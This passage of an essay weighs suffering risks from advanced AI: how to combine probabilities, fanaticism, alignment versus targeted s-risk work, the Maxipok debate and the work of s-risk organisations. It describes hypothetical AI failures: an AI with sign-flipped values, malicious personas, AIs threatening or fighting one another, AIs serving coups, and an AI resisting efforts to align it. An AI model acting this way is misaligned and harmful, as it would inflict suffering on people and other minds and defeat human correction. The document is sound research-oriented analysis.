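For a starting estimate, Baumann looks at how other bad things vary in size. Research on war suggests that casualties follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest. Its Gini coefficient is 1/(2a − 1), where a smaller a puts more weight on the largest cases. If a is 1.1, the coefficient is 0.83, almost the same as for a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, but the worst 1% of cases account for 66% of the total under the Pareto distribution and 37% under the lognormal. Baumann considers it plausible, but not completely obvious, that people should focus on preventing the worst wars.

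Natural disasters show a similar pattern. *The Long Tail of Disaster* ranks disasters by cost and finds that the cost roughly halves each time the rank doubles. If that held exactly for the 125 costliest disasters, the top one would account for 18% of their total cost and the top ten for 54%. Baumann thinks it is right to focus on severe disasters, but notes that people seem to ignore conceivable ones that would be far worse, such as an earthquake that kills half the population.

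Crime gives weaker support. A murder is much worse than a theft, but it isn't obvious that the worst crimes do the most harm in total. Police forces spend a significant part of their resources, but not all, on the worst crimes.

Baumann thinks present-day suffering caused by humans doesn't really support the hypothesis. He finds it unclear whether factory farming is by far the largest source, as some people believe, because industrial fishing, insect farming and incidental harm to animals may also cause a great deal. But he acknowledges that this compares sources of suffering within one world, while the hypothesis compares possible worlds. Even if every possible world had a hundred equally large sources of suffering, one world could still contain a million times as much suffering as another.

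He also considers why the future might be more extreme than these examples. Most futures may contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. He isn't convinced that this makes the future special, since wars also vary in severity by many orders of magnitude. He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to addressing worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

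That is a sensible default, but people's usual behavior is weak evidence for it. They may neglect extreme disasters because they have never seen one, rather than because those disasters matter less.

### Before and after the fact

Baumann's conclusion applies to our advance estimates of suffering. He imagines that civilisation eventually settles into a stable state, which includes how much power different values have, how well the main actors cooperate and how advanced technology is. For each state, S is the amount of suffering we would now expect it to lead to, given our uncertainty. One could also use the state of the world at an earlier point, such as the arrival of transformative AI.

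The after-the-fact version uses the amount of suffering each future would actually contain. Suppose the universe has a 1% chance of being a million times larger than we think. Suppose also that powerful AIs are equally likely to cooperate or fight, and that fighting causes three times as much suffering as cooperation, whatever the size of the universe. After the fact, the worst 1% of outcomes are those with the large universe, and they contain 99.99% of expected suffering. Before the fact, we average over both sizes, and the half of futures in which AIs fight contains 75% of expected suffering.

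Baumann thinks extreme outcomes are more likely to dominate after the fact than before it, but prefers to use the before-the-fact version to guide action. In the example, people might be able to prevent the fighting, but they can't change the size of the universe.

### Combining the routes

An estimate for one route to astronomical suffering isn't an estimate for all of them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that any one of many independent routes would be enough. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, people could still spread factory farming or build a permanent tyranny. If the routes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and they really are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

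1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

With ten routes at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

The number of routes matters less when their probabilities are very unequal. The illustrative chances of an s-risk are 0.5% from threats, 2.2% from by-products while people stay in control, 0.025% from cruel rulers and 0.006% from a sign flip. Together they come to about 2.7%, most of it from by-products. Reaching even 1% would take about 168 independent routes as unlikely as the sign flip.

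Independence is also a poor assumption, because the routes have causes in common. Several depend on whether digital minds can feel, and others on whether the people in charge care about suffering. Suppose that ten routes are possible only if some shared cause occurs, which has a 2% chance, and that each route then has a 50% chance. Each still has an overall chance of 1%, but the chance that at least one occurs is

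0.02 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) = 0.01998

or about 2% instead of 9.6%. If the routes were mutually exclusive, the answer would be 10%. That can happen too, since a single ruler with complete control leaves no rivals to make threats. Whatever the connections between them, ten routes at 1% each must have a combined chance between 1% and 10%.

Expected suffering is easier to combine, because one can multiply each route's chance by the suffering it would cause and add the results without assuming the routes are independent. This works as long as the amounts of suffering add up, which they don't if two routes would use the same galaxies.

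The sign-flip argument is instead conjunctive, meaning that all its conditions have to hold, so each extra condition lowers the probability. Common causes make it more likely that all the conditions hold. If five conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is about 3% when they are independent and 50% when they always hold or fail together. For five routes with the same probabilities, this dependence lowers the chance that at least one occurs from 97% to 50%.

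Both kinds of argument are easy to abuse. Someone who wants a low probability can keep adding conditions the scenario must meet, and someone who wants a high one can count variations of the same scenario as separate routes. Splitting a 1% route into ten variants leaves the total probability at 1%.

The two arguments are compatible because the conjunctive one is about a single route to a strong dystopia, while the disjunctive one is about s-risks in general. Two other routes to a strong dystopia are a villainous persona and a ruler who orders as much suffering as possible, with illustrative probabilities of 0.001% and 0.00025%. If the routes are mutually exclusive, adding these two raises the total probability of a strong dystopia to 0.00725% and lowers the break-even value of R from 833 to about 690.

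### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

If enough suffering is at stake, multiplying it by a tiny probability still gives a large number. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes Yudkowsky's thought experiment about this, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the number of victims until paying seems better than taking even a minuscule risk.

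In *Review of the book*, Rozas (2023) objects to Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) on the grounds that, if only expected value matters, preventing an outcome with any nonzero probability can become the top priority, provided it is bad enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

Giving up fanaticism has some support. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* discusses the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles each time a coin lands heads and the game ends at the first tails. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic would prefer it to saving any finite number of lives, even though every possible prize is finite. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds two recent arguments for fanaticism unpersuasive.

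One alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold. If we ignore everything below 1 in 10,000, we ignore the 0.006% chance of a strong dystopia, and weak dystopias account for all the expected suffering, whereas a threshold of 1 in a million would count that chance in full.

The line at 1 in a million comes from *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which argues that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots still train for it. Astronomers look for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although the chance of such a collision is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. The post also shows that a cut-off can go wrong when small risks add up. Crossing a road once without looking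 carries a tiny risk of injury, but never looking is dangerous. Similarly, if a hundred different bugs each had a 0.00006% chance of causing a sign flip, a strict cut-off would ignore them all and miss a total risk of 0.006%.

The illustrative sign-flip estimate is 60 times the suggested line, but if f is one in a million, the estimate falls to 0.000006%, well below the line. A commenter on the post proposed a different test, under which a tiny probability is acceptable if good evidence supports it, as with asteroids, but not if somebody more or less made it up. The sign-flip estimate fails that test. The post's author preferred to lower the number to allow for weak evidence, then take the result at face value, which seems better than ignoring the risk. For example, if we think the estimate is probably ten times too high, we can lower it to 0.0006%, and the break-even R becomes about 8,300.

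A similar worry is that any one person can make only a tiny difference. A reply titled *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* argues that each additional dollar in a large project always has a small chance of deciding its success. Spending that dollar is a Pascalian gamble only if the whole route to success is very unlikely.

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists other alternatives, including bounded utilities, which limit how much any outcome can count. If no future can count as more than 500 times as bad as an average weak dystopia, strong dystopias can't reach an R of 833.

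*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that, under certain conditions, this rule supports most of the plausible conclusions of expected-value reasoning and avoids most of the strange ones, provided the person choosing is uncertain enough about how good the world will be whatever they do. Under this rule, whether a 0.006% chance should decide what we do depends partly on that uncertainty, so no single cut-off applies in every case.

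Some theories instead give the worst cases extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons to do this. People who can't give a scenario a precise probability may assume an unfavourable probability, and people who dislike risk may care more about bad scenarios. If the chance of a strong dystopia could be anywhere between 0.0001% and 0.1%, someone who assumes the worst would use 0.1%, and the break-even R would fall to 50.

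The comparison to Pascal's mugging is also imperfect, because a mugger can keep raising the number of victims he threatens, while a strong dystopia is already near the physical limit. If the average weak dystopia is at −1 on a scale whose worst point is −100, a strong one can't be more than 100 times as bad. The comparison is more troubling when somebody weighs a strong dystopia against helping people today, because the difference in scale is astronomical.

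The objection has less force against s-risks as a whole. Rozas reports that Baumann puts their probability at 1 in 1,000 or higher. That is another guess, but few people ignore a danger of that size. Rozas adds that people who reject fanaticism can work on risks that are more likely and less severe, which describes many weak dystopias.

### Whether anyone can influence the worst outcomes

Even if the worst futures hold most expected suffering, people may not be able to do much about them. Baumann suggests that some futures may contain so much suffering precisely because it is hard to prevent there. What matters for a particular action is

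chance × badness × fraction of the risk that the action removes

At the break-even point, the product of the first two terms is the same for weak and strong dystopias. If a year's work could remove 1% of the risk of weak dystopias but only 0.1% of the risk of strong ones, working on weak dystopias would prevent ten times as much suffering. R would have to rise to about 8,300 for work on strong dystopias to prevent as much.

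Some of the worst outcomes may be easier to influence than milder ones. If a sign flip is an ordinary bug, a simple extra check of the code might remove it. People might have almost no way to affect a war between superintelligences once it has begun, even if it led only to a weak dystopia.

Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, warns that our intuitions may also mislead us. Reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 feels like a greater achievement than reducing it from 100 to 90, although both prevent the same amount, so people may undervalue small improvements to terrible futures. But people tend to overestimate their control over events, which could make them too confident that they can change the distant future.

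Uncertainty about what an action will affect makes large differences between priorities less credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact* compares one project that seems likely to spare a billion beings from suffering with another that seems likely to spare a thousand. If there is a 10% chance that the second would also spare a billion, its expected benefit is

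0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,000,900

which is only about ten times less than the first. The same could be true of work on weak and strong dystopias, since teaching AIs to bargain safely, for example, might help prevent both. The argument fails if we have good reason to think the second project could never have such a large effect.

An action can also make things worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* points out that alien civilisations may create s-risks too, so humanity's survival could either reduce or increase total suffering. A calculation that counts only the suffering humans might cause is therefore incomplete.

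## Dividing effort between alignment and suffering-focused work

More alignment work makes some dystopias less likely and others more likely, so the choice between alignment and work aimed at s-risks depends on which routes to dystopia matter most. The next table lists the probable effect of more alignment work on each route and a measure that targets that route directly.

| Route to a dystopia | Effect of more alignment work | Targeted measure |
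|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | Raises the risk, unless the work includes protection against flips | Hyperexistential separation, which keeps the design far from hellish ones; extra checks of the code |
| Villainous persona | Probably lowers it, if training gives the AI a stable good character | Monitoring persona features; testing with prompts that resemble the training data |
| Threats and war between AIs | Mixed, because an AI that cares about people gives its rivals something to threaten | Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements; training that doesn't reward spite |
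| Cruel rulers | Raises it, if the AI obeys whoever controls it | AIs that obey the law and refuse to help with coups |
| Near miss | Raises it at first and lowers it later | Keeping the AI correctable; giving early systems only narrow tasks |
| By-products of a misaligned AI | Lowers it | Finding ways for AIs to learn without anything like pain |
| By-products while people stay in control | Little effect if the AI does what its owners ask; lowers it if the AI follows what people would want on reflection | Legal protection for digital minds; research on which systems can feel |

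The LessWrong user who dismissed worst-case hell suspected that people who talk about s-risks mostly picture the first row, an AI with its values reversed. That picture leads some people to conclude, mistakenly, that s-risk work is pointless because sign flips are so unlikely, and others to think, also mistakenly, that a safeguard against flips would solve the problem. In the illustrative estimates, a sign flip has a 0.006% chance of causing an s-risk, and all the routes together have about a 2.7% chance. Perfect protection against flips would therefore remove only about 0.2% of the total probability.

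### The case for putting s-risks first

*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* ranks s-risk work above alignment on importance, tractability and neglectedness, which effective altruists often use to compare problems. One can combine the three roughly as

value of one more researcher = importance × tractability / number of researchers

where tractability is the share of the problem that a field solves each time it doubles in size. The post guesses that a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, an extra researcher would achieve ten times as much on s-risks. If s-risks were only a tenth as tractable, that advantage would disappear.

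The post argues that reducing s-risks is more tractable than alignment. Alignment means trying to give AIs something like human values, which puts its supporters in conflict with an AI that has almost any other values. Their only advantage is a head start of a decade or two. An AI that doesn't want human values will also resist being given them, so even a working method of alignment might be hard to deploy.

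Preventing war between AIs doesn't create this conflict, because most AIs would benefit. The post's example is escrow, in which a neutral party holds the goods until both sides have delivered. This lets two people who don't trust each other trade something they might otherwise fight over. If researchers found similar tools for AIs, they could publish them where future AIs would learn about them in training, and any reasonably rational AI would adopt them voluntarily.

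If these tools are so useful, superintelligent AIs might invent them without our help. Human work would then matter only if AIs would otherwise get them too late, perhaps after making commitments they couldn't take back. The value of this work therefore depends on when AIs would fail to use safe Pareto improvements by default, a question the Center on Long-Term Risk has studied.

The post also compares alignment to target shooting. Missing the people beside you is much easier than hitting the centre of the target, so avoiding a few terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving one very good one. The analogy assumes the shooter can roughly aim the gun. If nobody can influence an AI's goals, nobody can steer it away from the terrible outcomes either, although most possible goals wouldn't lead to them anyway.

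A neglected problem is more likely to be an opportunity if people have overlooked it than if they have studied it and given up. Comments under the post offer some support for the view that people have overlooked s-risks. One commenter said that past trauma related to pain made it hard to think about s-risks, and guessed that others in the field might avoid the subject for similar reasons. Another thought that people are complacent about anything that doesn't directly affect them, and that asking readers to take a specific action would work better than asking why they don't care.

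The post doesn't ask alignment researchers with promising ideas to change fields. It would prefer to recruit people who currently work on neither problem.

### The case for alignment as the solution to both

The LessWrong user replied that alignment is roughly the way to solve both problems, because people would need to be better at alignment than they are now to make an AI reliably avoid either extinction or hell. The user accepted that s-risks might deserve priority over alignment if reversed values or weak dystopias were fairly likely, but thought neither was. The disagreement is therefore partly about probabilities, and the reply would be much weaker if by-products or threats turned out to be more likely than the user believed.

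Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could either cause s-risks or prevent them. Some AI safety work would help with both extinction and s-risks, and other safeguards may help specifically against s-risks. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. Their claim about probability is much stronger than the illustrative estimates, which put s-risks at a few percent.

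Lukas Gloor, the second of these authors, has developed the argument further on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks people who care mainly about suffering have a strong reason to support alignment, because a misaligned AI might create suffering as a by-product. But alignment research also changes how alignment fails, since some AIs that would have had goals unrelated to ours become near misses instead.

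In an early essay, he expected alignment work that ignored this danger to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering, and work that addressed it very carefully to be strongly positive. He later wrote that it was hard to tell whether extra alignment work increases or decreases s-risks. AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher stopped, so one researcher's decision changes less than a comparison between alignment and no alignment would suggest. Because alignment work affects s-risks indirectly and could increase or decrease them, he expects its effect to be smaller than that of the best targeted measures. He therefore thinks people could combine projects in a way that makes successful alignment more likely and reduces s-risks overall.

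Targeted work doesn't depend on alignment succeeding, since someone who expects alignment to fail could still try to influence what kind of misaligned AI people build. Gloor suggests, for example, training early systems not to reason about distant superintelligences, which might otherwise be able to threaten them. Developers could also avoid building powerful AIs that don't care about people and have little to lose, and try to make competing AIs more alike so that they can cooperate more easily.

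He acknowledges that the main weakness of such plans is that they require people to predict what will happen after world-transforming AIs arrive, much further ahead than anyone has shown that forecasting works. He answers that agents keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change, so if people can influence a powerful AI's goals and how it makes decisions, they don't have to predict every situation it will face. This is plausible if the AI's goals are stable, but it helps little if they drift.

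Gloor also thinks alignment researchers are better placed to find these measures than the people who first worked on s-risks, who were drawn to the subject by their moral views and mostly hadn't studied how AI systems are built or trained. He wants alignment researchers who think about the broader future to watch for opportunities, though he doesn't say that every alignment researcher should switch to suffering-focused work. Some opportunities may appear only when it is clearer what transformative AI will look like.

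### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Moral views affect this choice at least as much as the probabilities do. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* gives an exchange rate of about 300 million seconds of bliss for one second of extreme suffering, but argues that s-risks would deserve priority even at a much lower rate.

The LessWrong user also gives suffering more weight than happiness, but nowhere near that much. They might refuse an even chance of a strong dystopia or a strong utopia, but would perhaps accept a 10% chance of the dystopia and a 90% chance of the utopia. Let k again be the amount of good needed to make up for an equal amount of bad. If refusing the gamble means an empty universe, accepting it makes sense when

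0.9 > 0.1 × k

so k must be below 9. Refusing the even gamble implies a k above 1. These limits would change if refusing meant keeping something better than an empty universe, and a person who simply dislikes risk might refuse for that reason.

With a k of 300 million, the same gamble would be acceptable only if the chance of a strong dystopia were below about 1 in 300 million. The highest risks the two people would accept for a utopia therefore differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

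The LessWrong user argues for a lower k because people usually compare extreme dystopias with life today rather than with a really good future. A superintelligence might redesign minds so that they no longer get used to good things, without removing their capacity for boredom or reducing them to machines for pleasure. Happiness could then be far more intense than anything we know.

Evolution offers some support for this. An animal can lose all its reproductive prospects within minutes by dying, but hardly anything can improve them by as much in that time. There was therefore more selection pressure for the capacity to feel terrible pain than for the capacity to feel equally intense joy. Minds that people designed for happiness might not have this imbalance.

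Gloor mentions that argument too, but isn't sure technology would remove the difference, because creating happiness may never have the same moral urgency as relieving agony. He also thinks a dystopia can contain more of what people consider bad than a utopia can contain of what they consider good. Many people want freedom, real choices and contact with reality, which are hard to provide together. A dystopia can be repetitive and lonely and offer no choices.

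Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends preventing bad things, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends bringing about good ones. How a view is classified therefore depends on facts as well as values. Gloor classes classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he expects the future to offer more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If the future looked bad enough, the same values would become downside-focused.

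Gloor puts the dividing line between upside-focused and downside-focused views at a k of roughly 100, or perhaps 1,000 to be cautious, when comparing extreme suffering with the best possible happiness. By that standard, the LessWrong user is upside-focused, while a k of 300 million is far into the downside-focused range. A commenter objected that the label "downside-focused" covers views with little in common, since some allow happiness to outweigh suffering and others never do. Gloor replied that the label is meant to group views by their practical implications, and that these views still tend to recommend similar projects for the long-term future.

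The difference is clearest for extinction risks that don't involve AI. Upside-focused people want to prevent them because an empty universe would contain none of the good they hope for. Downside-focused people have much less reason to prioritise preventing them, because a surviving civilisation might spread suffering through space. Gloor nevertheless rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely. He thinks people owe respect and cooperation to those with other goals, and that a downside-focused person can also care about the survival of everyone alive today.

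Upside-focused people also have reasons to support some s-risk work. They may be unsure of their own values, or willing to help people with different values when this requires little sacrifice. Gloor compares them to parents who want a large family and have a duty to take reasonable precautions against any of their children having a miserable life.

A common reply is that people should first ensure humanity's survival and then let wiser descendants decide how much suffering matters. Gloor thinks this overestimates the benefit of deferring the decision. If careful and compassionate people control the future, most of the terrible outcomes have already been avoided. Deferring does nothing about futures in which such people never gain control, and those probably contain most of the suffering.

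### Working through the choice

Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of extreme success and one project could raise this to 30%. A second project costs the same and targets weak dystopias, perhaps by teaching AIs to bargain safely. The numbers below are invented, except for the last column, which comes from the sign-flip formula with illustrative values of r = 0.3 and f = 0.001.

| | Good future | Extinction or another empty future | Weak dystopia | Strong dystopia |
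|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 19.994% | 76% | 4% | 0.006% |
| Alignment project | 29.991% | 65% | 5% | 0.009% |
| Targeted project | 19.994% | 77% | 3% | 0.006% |

The alignment project makes a strong dystopia 50% more likely, because more AIs are aligned well enough for a flip to be disastrous. Under the table's assumptions, it also makes near misses more common. The targeted project turns some weak dystopias into empty universes and has no other effect.

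Let a good future score 100 points, an empty one 0, an average weak dystopia −1 and a strong dystopia −100, and multiply the negative scores by k. The alignment project is then worth

0.09997 × 100 − k × (0.01 × 1 + 0.00003 × 100) = 9.997 − 0.013 × k

and the targeted project is worth 0.01 × k. The next table compares the two, along with a plan that splits the same budget between them. It assumes that half the money achieves half as much.

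| How to spend the budget | Value if k is 1 | Value if k is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All on alignment | 9.98 | −3.0 |
| All on the targeted project | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 40% on alignment, 60% on the targeted project | 4.0 | 4.8 |

When k is 1, the alignment project is about a thousand times as valuable as the targeted one. The targeted project becomes the more valuable one when k passes about 435, which is within the range where Gloor places his dividing line. When k is above about 769, the alignment project is worse than doing nothing.

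These results depend heavily on the guess about near misses. If the alignment project instead reduced the chance of a weak dystopia from 4% to 3.5%, with extinction at 66.5%, it would be worth

9.997 + 0.002 × k

and would be better than nothing at every k. The targeted project would still overtake it, but only above a k of about 1,250. Even in this version, the project would increase expected suffering if a strong dystopia were more than about 167 times as bad as an average weak one. The scores above make it 100 times as bad.

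The 40/60 split illustrates the kind of package Gloor has in mind. In the original version, it is worth 3.999 + 0.0008 × k, so it improves the future at every k and also reduces expected suffering. If more than about 43% of the budget went to alignment, expected suffering would rise. Someone who is sure of their k would do better to put all the money into one project. The split makes sense for people who are uncertain, or who want to cooperate with others whose values differ. Diminishing returns would be another reason to split the budget.

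If the full alignment project also included protection against flips that lowered r from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance of a strong dystopia would go back down to 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.006%. People who want a utopia would give up only the resources spent on that protection.

The example also shows why ranking causes by probability alone is a mistake. If neither project goes ahead, an empty future is 19 times as likely as a weak dystopia, so this method would put extinction first regardless of a person's values. Among dystopias, strong ones account for only 0.15% of the probability but 13% of the expected badness.

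Scoring extinction at 0 is a simplification that favours the targeted project, because it ignores the billions of people whom a misaligned AI would kill. On some moral views, people who already exist matter a great deal, but creating new happy people has little value. Someone who holds such a view can be downside-focused about the distant future and still give high priority to preventing extinction.

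### Whether futures are either very good or worthless

Bostrom proposed a rule, Maxipok, that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If Maxipok is right, s-risk work matters only to the extent that it prevents such a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, argues that Maxipok depends on an assumption it calls Dichotomy: almost every future is either very good or close to worthless, whatever we do. If Dichotomy holds, making a survivable future somewhat better would hardly be worth the effort.

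The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts:

change in value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people avoid it. The letter x marks the action, and b marks what would happen without it. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse. If a future with neither extinction nor that government is worth 100, the first part, the gain from lower extinction risk, is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second part, the loss from authoritarian control, is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though it makes the future 4 points worse on average.

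The paper considers three defences of Dichotomy and finds none adequate. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing moral arguments that could change his mind. Another is that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that only a civilisation devoted to them would have much value. The paper leaves open whether this is true.

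The remaining defence is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. A future with a hundred billion happy, free people might already be close to as good as possible. But even if goodness has a limit, it seems implausible that badness does, because a hell with ten times as many victims appears to be about ten times as bad. Futures with negative value could then vary enormously in how bad they are, with no lower limit to make them cluster.

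If the ceiling were near the level of one such happy civilisation, the worst use of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The paper treats this as a problem for the view. It is also an extreme case of the exchange rates above, because a person can have a huge k by limiting how much happiness counts, without thinking any single moment of pain is especially important.

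A more general objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. Star systems are so far apart that each might be easy to defend, in which case the first division could last indefinitely. Suppose that a flourishing civilisation holds 90% of the resources and a cruel one holds 10%. If each makes the best or worst possible use of its share, the total is

0.9 × 100 − k × 0.1 × 100 = 90 − 10 × k

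A classical utilitarian scores this future at 80, someone with a k of 9 scores it at 0, and someone with a k of 1,000 scores it at −9,910. Shifting one percentage point of the resources from the cruel group to the other group would improve the future on all three views, even though it would not prevent an existential catastrophe in the usual sense.

The paper recommends working on "grand challenges" instead of following Maxipok. It defines grand challenges as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the example with two projects, the targeted project increases expected value by 0.05% if k is 1 and by just over 0.1% if k is 2. Someone who gives suffering only twice the weight of happiness could therefore count that small project as part of a grand challenge.

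Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, and that its occasional failures don't show that another rule works better. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on avoiding extinction than on which values or institutions should last. Another critic doubted that the future would contain many lives worse than not existing, since people could choose to end them, but made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. Gloor had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that an engineer could design a being that always prefers to keep existing, even in constant agony. A prisoner or a simulated mind might also have no way to end its life.

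### What s-risk organisations do now

Two small organisations focus on s-risks. The older, the Center on Long-Term Risk, states in *About us* that its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, and that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. It also commits to cooperating with people who hold other values. Its institutional donors include Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

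The Center on Long-Term Risk's experimental work is close to mainstream alignment research. In 2025, it contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment and led work on inoculation prompting, because it considers malicious personas an especially worrying alignment failure for s-risks. Its conceptual work concerns safe Pareto improvements. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists personas and safe Pareto improvements as its two research streams for the first half of the year. Gloor's complaint that s-risk researchers lack technical skills is therefore less true now than when he made it.

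The organisation is still small enough for a few departures to matter. It sought $400,000 for 2026 to hire one to three experimental researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep a year's reserves. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, and its community work suffered from the loss of staff. In August, its research director, Mia Taylor, left for Forethought. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) said she expected to do more good working on other priorities for the long-term future. This is one informed person's judgement about her own work, so it is weak evidence against the claim that s-risks are the best use of an extra researcher.

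The Center for Reducing Suffering concentrates on suffering-focused ethics and on avoiding the worst outcomes. It grew from three people to seven in 2025, and it runs an introductory fellowship for people new to s-risks. According to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it relies entirely on individual donors and sought $200,000 to keep expanding in 2026.

Other organisations work on some of the same dangers for different reasons. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million, partly for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and space governance. That is six and a half times what the two s-risk organisations sought together, although the requests cover different periods and none is a complete budget. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* (2025) describes a framework for research on digital minds and a forthcoming model for assessing whether AI systems are conscious.

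This overlap makes neglectedness hard to measure. Counting only people who call their work s-risk research leaves out those who study coups, digital minds or malicious personas. The estimate that a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment also doesn't show that some routes to an s-risk are more neglected than others. Suffering that arises as a by-product while people stay in control accounts for most of the illustrative chance of an s-risk, yet neither of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research streams is directly about it.
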